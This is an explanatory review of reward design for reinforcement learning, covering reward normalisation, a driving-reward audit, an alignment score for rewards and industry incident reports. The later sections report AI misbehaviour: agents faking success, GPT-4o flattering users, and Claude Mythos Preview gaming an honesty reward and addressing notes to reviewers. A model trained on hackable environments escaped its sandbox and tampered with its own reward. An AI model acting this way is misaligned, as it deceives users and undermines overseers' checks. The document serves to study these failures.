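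Moskovitz and colleagues then let the weights change during training to hold each component near its proxy point. The best version outperformed ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results, as did proxy points found one component at a time.

The researchers attribute the shift in the proxy points to correlation between the components, but they studied only one pair, so they could not test this by varying the correlation. The peak is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and no run reached it. Finding the proxy points took ten runs and access to the true objective, although a version of the method that searched for them during a single run also did well.

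### Normalising several rewards

With several rewards, GRPO normally adds them up and then normalises the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this discards information. For example, two answers to a question might be scored on two criteria worth 1 each. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2, and the average and standard deviation are both 1. The advantages are again −1 and +1, so meeting both criteria counts no more than meeting one.

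The problem is smaller in larger groups. If three answers have totals of 0, 1 and 2, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the answer that meets both criteria gets a higher advantage than the one that meets only one. But a group whose best answer meets only one criterion can still have as much influence on training as a group whose best answer meets both.

Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, adds the results and rescales the sums across the whole batch. Before rescaling, the pair with totals of 0 and 1 still has advantages of −1 and +1, while the pair with 0 and 2 now has −2 and +2.

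Conflicting rewards cause a further problem, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes. When one reward tends to be high where another is low, the totals become nearly equal, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. For example, consider four answers scored for correctness and brevity:

| Answer | Correct | Brief | Total | Total normalised | Normalised separately |
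|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.73 | −0.11 |

D is only slightly longer than C, but normalising the total reward gives D a far lower score than the rest. Normalising each reward separately keeps the difference small. Neither method scores the correct answers above C, because the designer gave correctness and brevity equal weight.

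No one way of normalising rewards was best in both Wang's experiment and tests on calling software tools. In the tool tests, averaged over five runs, a small model trained with GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7 percent of answers, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent under ordinary GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation had prevented collapse in Wang's experiment, but in the tool tests it left the model with the correct format in 0 percent of answers. Conversely, when Wang normalised the prediction reward separately, the model avoided collapse but ended at 31.2 percent success, well below the 49.5 percent it reached without that reward.

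### Weights and conditions

Adjusting the weights of conflicting reward terms may do little to resolve the conflict. Liu and colleagues tested this with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and the models maximised it first. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points on the AIME competition problems.

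Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. The table shows accuracy on AIME, where the model had scored 55.4 percent before this training:

| Length reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| For short and correct answers only | 53.3% | 57.7% |

The two changes together beat the original model, but each one alone lowered accuracy below the starting point, so a researcher who tested them separately might have rejected both. The interaction is small. The condition adds 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, a difference of 1.5 points, while one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The combination also produced overlong answers 12.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for GDPO without the condition.

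*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training on the main reward alone collapsed, with the model calling tools excessively. Adding the other terms as a plain sum prevented the collapse, but performance declined. The best result came from making the extra terms depend on correctness and changing an algorithm setting that affects exploration. A preference for simplicity would have favored the one-term reward, which was the least safe choice here.

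### Which combinations to test

Measuring an interaction between two choices requires at least four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both. *NGRPO* (2025) reports such a comparison for two changes to GRPO. The baseline score was 28.33. One change raised it by 0.15 and the other by 1.23, but together they raised it by 2.21, so the interaction effect was 2.21 − 0.15 − 1.23 = 0.83. Testing changes only one at a time can also miss harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT, for example, combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

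Rewards should be compared using a separate measure of performance, since each reward favours agents trained on it. The result also should not depend on one lucky pairing of reward and algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used a separate measure and tested rewards with three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and 10 seeds, for 540 training runs each. Averaging over all the runs identifies rewards that work well across algorithms and settings. A designer committed to one algorithm would instead want the best reward for that algorithm, confirmed on fresh seeds.

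Testing every combination of reward choices soon takes too many runs. If each of k choices has two options, there are 2ᵏ combinations, which is 8 for three choices, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten, and each combination needs several seeds. Interactions also take more runs to detect than main effects. In a two-by-two experiment, the difference between a choice's two effects (the interaction) has twice the standard error of their average (the main effect). Detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect, with the same confidence, therefore takes about 16 times as many runs.

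Many choices hardly interact. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) tested six rewards for a generative model with seven ways of weighting the stages of generation, five scales and three seeds, for 630 runs. For most of the rewards, the best weighting was about the same at every scale, so a designer could choose the weighting first and the scale afterwards. One reward, labelled "Mixed", was a clear exception. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, though these often differ between datasets.

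When the budget for experiments is limited, it should go first to pairs of reward choices with a known reason to interact. For example, whether a bonus for progress changes the best policy can depend on the discount rate. A small dense reward needs testing with the normalisation method, especially if the model often fails. Reward terms that overlap, conflict or differ greatly in difficulty also need testing together.

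*Half-size designs* can save runs when there are many choices. If the two options of each choice are coded as −1 and +1, a half-size design includes only the combinations whose product is +1. With three choices, this leaves four combinations instead of eight, but in all four the level of complexity equals the product of the levels of alignment and density, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from the interaction between the other two. In Shihab and colleagues' results, the two effects have opposite signs, so a half-size design could hide most of the harm from complexity.

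With five choices of two options each, a half-size design tests 16 of the 32 possible combinations. The estimated effect of each choice is mixed only with the interaction among the other four, which is usually small. Each estimated two-way interaction is mixed with the interaction among the remaining three choices. A designer can use this design to find the large effects and then run all four combinations of any pair that seems to interact.

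## Evidence from published rewards, reward designers and incidents

Most designers choose a reward by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. Knox reports a survey of 24 experts in which 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way, and Booth and colleagues found that rewards designed this way often suit only one algorithm. But a designer can find some faults without training an agent, because the reward function alone determines which of two courses of events earns more.

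### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. For ten of these, they worked out the full reward function, usually with help from the researchers who had written it. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning sign.

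| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely gave a guarantee |
| Order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash earns more than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
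| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents misbehave in a way that the reward encourages | 1 case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers tuned the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount rate or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

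The check on the order of preference compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox gives a simple example of a reward that ranks them in the wrong order. If a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash, four good steps followed by a crash add up to 3, while staying parked earns 0.

All seven rewards with this fault contained shaping terms, such as a bonus for speed at every step, while the two that ranked the drives correctly contained none. The immediate cause was the weights on these terms, rather than dense feedback itself. In one reward for driving around a roundabout, the car collects about 600 points for speed before it crashes, then loses 10 for the crash. A penalty above about 660 would have ranked the parked car higher. Bonuses given at every step add up over the drive, but the crash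 penalty applies only once, so a designer who considers each weight separately can easily misjudge the balance.

Shaping terms can also directly discourage good driving. One reward penalised every lane change, including one that would move the car away from a pedestrian behaving erratically. Another kept a racing car in the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this was one reason the car didn't take the best line.

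Rewarding progress towards the destination can also go wrong, even though it seems close to the true objective. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would prefer the second.

### From reward weights to crashes per kilometre

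The check on risk tolerance converts a reward's weights into a crash rate. Knox and colleagues applied it to Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections. The car receives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Stays parked until the 20-second limit | 100 × (−0.01) | −1.0 |
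| Crashes halfway, after 2 seconds | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

This is one of the two rewards that rank a crash below staying parked. But no driver can be certain of avoiding a crash, so the reward also has to account for that risk. Compared with staying parked, a safe crossing gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so driving earns more than parking if the car makes more than 9.1/1.8 ≈ 5.1 safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, and the drive that ends in a crash covers half of that, so at break-even the car travels (5.1 + 0.5) × 20 ≈ 111 metres per crash, or about nine crashes per kilometre.

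The other reward that passed the earlier check breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to break even at that drunk driver's crash rate.

The result also depends on settings outside the reward function. Isele and colleagues used a time limit of 60 seconds for intersections where obstacles block the car's view. A car that stays parked until time runs out then loses 3 points instead of 1. If a safe crossing still takes 4 seconds, the break-even point rises to about 21 crashes per kilometre, so driving can crash more often and still score better than staying parked at the intersections where the car sees least.

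A low crash penalty may be deliberate, because an untrained agent crashes often. If each crash brings a very large penalty, the agent may learn to stay still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest writing a true reward with the full penalty, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it as the agent improves. Knox also warns about clipping, in which the training code limits each reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 is reduced to −1, the same size as a reward of +1 for arriving.

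To avoid choosing weights by trial and error, a designer could express every term in money. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020.

The audit shows that experts publish misaligned rewards, but not that these rewards caused harm. Many of the agents drove only in simulators. In all nine rewards, a completed drive earns more than a crash, so an agent that could drive safely would have good reason to do so. The faults matter when an agent can't drive safely, because these rewards still favour driving at crash rates that nobody would accept on a road. The sample is also small and ends in 2020. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which terms count as shaping is partly a matter of judgement.

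### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The crash check relies on a comparison about which almost everyone agrees. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* extends the idea to any set of behaviours that a person has ranked. It introduces the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

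TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the rankings are reversed.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that completes 90 percent of its drives and crashes on the rest earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a completed drive, staying parked, a crash and this policy) form six pairs. The reward ranks the other five pairs as people do, so its score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Lowering the return for a crash below −90 would raise the score to 1.

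The score only requires people to compare examples, not to write down the true objective. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the trajectories in each pair start under the same conditions and the task has no fixed end. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change it either.

To test whether the score helps designers, the researchers asked 11 practitioners to choose the better reward function in each of a set of pairs for the hungry-thirsty domain. The better one was the one that led to better performance across three learning algorithms and many settings. When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose correctly 65 percent of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. When they also saw the scores, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time, and their average workload rating fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale.

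However, the researchers generated the ranking in this study from the true objective rather than from a person's judgements, and they used the same objective to decide which reward was better. Participants therefore benefited from information that a designer usually lacks. The study shows that people can make good use of an accurate score, but it does not show that human judgements would produce one.

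Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human judgements and a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a vehicle must land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye, and the participants watched 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return their current weights gave each clip, but only six also saw the alignment score.

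Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference is just significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the groups are very small. The lower figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If a second reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled to about 40 percent.

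Tuning was still slow with the score. Participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the score directly. In three standard simulations, these models matched or outperformed models trained with the usual method for learning from preferences.

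The main difficulty in judging a reward before training is choosing which trajectories to compare. Suppose a person ranks 12 behaviours, which gives 66 pairs. The reward ranks 11 of them in the same order as the person, but it puts the twelfth, a loophole, first, while the person puts it last. The two rankings agree on 55 pairs and differ on 11, for a score of (55 − 11)/66 ≈ 0.67. Another reward might get the same score by misordering 11 pairs of mediocre behaviours, which would do much less harm, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward ranks highest. If nobody thinks to include the loophole, the first reward gets a perfect score. The boat race's score would have received a low rating only if someone had imagined a boat circling in the lagoon.

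The 2025 study recommends collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. This makes the set more likely to include a loophole, but loses some of the advantage of judging a reward before training. A low score is a good reason to reconsider a reward, while a high score is reassuring only if the trajectories are varied. Examining where the two rankings disagree also helps, especially when the disagreement involves the behaviour the reward ranks highest. In the study, 73 percent of participants preferred a version of the tool that showed these disagreements.

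### Advice from two design guides

In November 2025, 25 specialists from universities, industry and government met online to discuss how to train agents that defend computer networks. Hicks, Bates and colleagues turned the results into a guide, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026). They advise designers to justify a reward by the goal of the defence and to avoid unnecessary shaping. Ideally, they write, the reward should be sparse and based on a few situations that match the goal and that the agent can feasibly reach. They warn that detailed rewards can assign the same value to very different events, such as restoring an ordinary user's computer and restoring an operational server.

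As in Bates and colleagues' experiments, this works only if the agent earns the reward often enough to learn from it. To help, the guide suggests starting with small networks and moving to larger ones.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts from the objectives. The designer lists what the task should achieve and asks why each item matters until only fundamental objectives remain. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimize time". The designer then chooses a measurement for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds, and draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others.

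An algorithm uses this diagram to select the sufficient set of terms with the lowest total measurement cost, which may not be the set with the fewest terms. It treats a measurement as covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking and collisions depend only on speed and following distance. If measuring braking costs 2 and measuring collisions costs 5, rewarding both outcomes costs 7. If measuring speed costs 1 and measuring distance costs 2, rewarding both causes costs 3, so the algorithm would choose speed and distance.

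This step may conflict with the audit's advice. Knox and colleagues classified a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping, because it rewards a way of driving rather than its outcome. Replacing collisions with speed and distance is justified only if the diagram includes every important cause. Even then, ranking two drives by a weighted sum of speed and distance may give a different order from ranking them by number of collisions.

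In the last step, a person compares hypothetical outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one, to set the weights. With two terms, only the ratio of the weights matters. If both weights are positive, this ratio corresponds to an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, and each answer can halve the remaining range. Ten answers then narrow it to less than a tenth of a degree. Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other, since every question divides the range that is still possible. A mistaken answer can therefore exclude the correct weights without anyone noticing.

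Hicks and colleagues and Shi and Knox all advise designers to start from the goal and be wary of hand-made hints. They differ on how early to consider whether the agent can learn. Hicks and colleagues make a reachable reward part of the basic design. In Shi and Knox's framework, the designer adds shaping terms late, if the chosen terms give too little signal. Their method might also produce a reward with more terms for a computer network, because asking why a clean network matters could lead to separate terms for stolen data and interrupted services.

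Neither guide adds much new evidence. Hicks and Bates, who also carried out the cyber-defence experiments, offer expert opinion and a framework, not a new comparison of rewards. Contributions to the workshop were anonymous, so readers can't tell how many participants favoured sparse rewards. Shi and Knox contribute a procedure and mathematical guarantees. They cite the driving audit and the study by Booth and colleagues to show that designers need help. Knox co-authored both, as well as the 2025 work on scoring rewards, so the agreement among these publications is not independent confirmation.

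### What recurs in collected anecdotes

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved. Most of the surprises came up during other research rather than in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Some systems satisfied the wording of a task without doing what the researchers wanted. In one video game, an agent sought out its character's drug-induced hallucinations to fake success. Other systems broke constraints that their developers had thought secure. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models have not solved these problems and can make them worse.

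They also stress that the same kind of optimisation produces useful discoveries. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move called a shoulder hit, which it played on the fifth line of the board. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line, and some observers thought the program's operator had made a mistake. A shaping reward for conventional play would have discouraged the move. This supports Vasan and colleagues' view that a reward should not prescribe the method.

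Anecdotes like these are a poor guide to how often rewards are exploited, because people record the striking cases and forget the runs in which nothing unusual happened. They also rarely include a second run that changed only one feature of the reward, so it's hard to tell whether its density, its complexity or something else caused the behavior. Tests of current models don't give a single rate of cheating either, since the same models almost never cheated on one of Roth and colleagues' benchmarks but cheated most of the time on another.

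### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

Companies' reports on their own failures give more detail about the training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

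OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

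As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.4 more than a flattering one, and two new signals each give the flattering answer 0.3 more. The honest answer still wins by 0.1 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if both are added. The preferred behaviour switches suddenly even though the rewards only add up, and testing each new signal separately with the main one would miss the switch.

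In OpenAI's tests, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so they were hardly an independent check on it. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

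OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

The incident supports the advice to consider how reward choices interact, and it shows why a designer needs a measure of success other than the reward. It is unclear how much the user ratings contributed, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison between the full update and versions with one change removed.

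### Faulty training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed training from an earlier version of the model.

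The honesty reward illustrates the risk of adding terms to a reward function. It was meant to bring the reward closer to the true objective, but caveats were evidently easier to produce than honesty. A designer who checked only whether the reward covered honesty would have missed the problem.

By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to those in use for about a month and rebuilt the system. During this time it flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. This figure also includes broken tasks and incorrect settings, so it is not a rate of reward hacking. It may also miss some faults, since Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors as false alarms.

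Anthropic says that environments contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour if a model can cheat in them, or can succeed only by cheating. The second case resembles the experiments in *Kevin*, where a weak model copied the reference program because it could rarely earn a reward honestly. Describing the task in a way that matches the true objective does little to help when only dishonest attempts earn a reward.

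To test how much these faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's released models.

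Most incident reports lack a comparison like this one, which suggests that rewarding cheating on ordinary tasks can lead to much more serious misconduct elsewhere. However, the model trained on the 80 environments also had more reinforcement learning than its earlier version. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the effect of the loopholes from that of the additional training.
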